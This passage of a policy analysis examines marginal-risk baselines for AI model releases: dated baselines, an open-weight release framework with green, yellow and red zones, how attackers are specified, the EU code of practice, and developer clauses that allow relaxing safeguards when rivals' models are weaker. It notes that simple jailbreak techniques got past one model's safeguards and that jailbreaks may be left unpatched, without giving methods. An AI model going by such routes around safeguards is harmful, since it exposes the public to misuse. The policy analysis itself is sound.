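One way to stop the baseline from drifting is to fix its date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does this for one threshold, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so each later release faces the same test however many dangerous models rivals have published.

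A baseline fixed at one date becomes less useful as the years pass. By 2030 a new model could be far more dangerous than anything from 2023 and still give attackers nothing they couldn't already download for free. Blocking its release would prevent very little harm. A dated baseline is better for tracking how much total risk has grown than for estimating how much one more release would add.

Developers could instead agree on a cumulative limit. If they allowed the risk to double from a chosen starting point, and each release raised it 10% above the previous level, seven releases would fit and the eighth would not. The eighth developer could fairly object that its model was no worse than the others. Measuring the total would also be very difficult, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Tse and colleagues propose a more modest step, periodically reviewing whether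 the overall trend calls for a different release threshold.

A third option is to count only models with working safeguards in the baseline. In the example with the hosted company and the open-weight developer, each would then assume that the other had done its part, so neither could use the other's weakness as an excuse. Patching would appear to prevent 56 points of harm instead of 8, and withholding would appear to prevent 54 instead of 6.

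The obvious objection is that a rule that assumes rivals behave well could penalise openness and protect almost nobody if they don't. If the open-weight developer withholds its model and the hosted company never patches, harm falls only from 99 to 93, and everyone loses the benefits of the open model. Another developer might publish something similar a month later, eliminating even that reduction.

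This objection is strong when an equally capable open-weight model is already public, because nobody can recall it. It is weaker when the alternative is a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the company can still fix it. A sensible compromise would be to include published weights in the baseline but exclude weaknesses that someone could still fix. Open-weight developers could then no longer cite jailbreaks of hosted models, while hosted companies could still cite open-weight models for tasks those models can do. Unfortunately, once one developer published a dangerous model, all the others could treat the damage as permanent, so the least cautious developer would set the standard.

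European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the baseline tightens as trains become safer. With AI it can loosen instead, because each capable model with weak safeguards becomes part of the baseline for the next developer.

### What current rules require

The rules in force give marginal risk very different roles, and most of them are voluntary.

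#### The open-weight framework of November 2026

The framework by Tse and colleagues is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai. It sorts releases into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even for copies that someone has maliciously modified.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
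- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

Because safeguards on open-weight models are so easy to remove, the framework treats these models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones. It also calls for developers to test how capable a model becomes after tampering. Developers can count the exclusion of dangerous material from the training data toward a model's safety, but not filters that users can switch off.

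Marginal risk determines how much scrutiny a release needs. Open-weight models that exceed the best closed models need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, those at the same level need standardised tests, and those well below it need lighter measures. This saves effort on harmless releases, but the baseline moves. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model of a given ability needs less testing each month, even though it can do just as much damage. The red zone's boundaries limit this problem because they are fixed descriptions of unacceptable outcomes. The comparison also ignores whether attackers can actually use the closed models, so a well-guarded model raises the baseline as much as one that is easy to jailbreak.

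Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents the company's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable way to publish. The model probably does not qualify for the green zone, because simple techniques got past its safeguards most of the time and it could build complete exploits. Delaying publication of the weights by two weeks is a very mild yellow-zone measure.

#### Saying who the attacker is

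A baseline has to assume a particular attacker, since only some attackers can run the largest open-weight models. Zhang, whose taxonomy of threat actors appeared in August 2026, wants developers to specify the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance. The choice of attacker affects, for example, how many attempts the model gets at each task. A hundred attempts might represent a patient, well-funded group, and five an amateur.

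Zhang compared the safety policies that 12 developers had published by April 2026. Magic, a coding company, described an attacker as a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no safety policies, although they have the least control over their models after release.

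#### The European code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to set an absolute standard. Under Measure 5.1, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), signatories must use suitable safety measures throughout a model's life to keep its systemic risks acceptable. This includes the period after release, when companies patch jailbreaks.

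The code leaves open whether a company can treat a risk as more acceptable because of a rival's model. Williams and colleagues write that Commitment 6, which covers protecting weights from theft, appears to allow a comparison with open-weight models. That makes sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. They found it less clear whether a company may make the same comparison for its safeguards against misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California law, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

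#### Clauses about rivals' models

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 considered competitors' models in some way. The table includes changes companies have made since then.

| Company | Date of policy | How a rival's model can matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under several conditions |
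| Anthropic | July 2026 | Anthropic may cite marginal risk to justify going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The company may lower its security if comparable public models have weaker security |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Tests measure what a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Tests measure what a model adds beyond public research and existing tools |

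OpenAI's clause is the most explicit permission to relax safeguards. The company must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are useful, but the last is easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards, because slightly stronger protection is enough.

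The clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the whole framework after Astra approached the Critical level. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, and an expense like that gives a company a commercial reason to ask whether its rivals are paying it too.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed commitments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. As an exception, if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards while urging the US government to regulate. The July 2026 policy drops both the exception and much of the promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations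 for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow on its own.

Some of Anthropic's protections no longer depend on what its competitors do. It plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its original ones on models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The existence of a comparable open-weight model would not justify an end to patching jailbreaks that get past these classifiers. If Anthropic relies on a marginal-risk argument when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

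GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cautiously favoured the change, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Both assessments seem fair. A company that admits its safeguards depend on its rivals is easier to hold to account than one that quietly drops a promise, but its users have less to rely on.

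A company that wants to use a marginal-risk clause has to assess its rival's safeguards, which is difficult. It can test whether a jailbreak works on the rival's model, but it can't see how many accounts the rival closes or how quickly it notices misuse. It will therefore tend to underestimate the rival's defences and relax its own too far. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections without having established whether the model needed them.

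These clauses cover broad decisions about safeguards, whereas companies decide whether to patch jailbreaks one report at a time. A company could leave a jailbreak unfixed because an open-weight model gives the same help, without invoking a clause or announcing anything. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale encourages this kind of judgement by giving the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools. Publishing the comparison behind each such rating, with the date and the models tested, would let outsiders check whether the comparison still holds.
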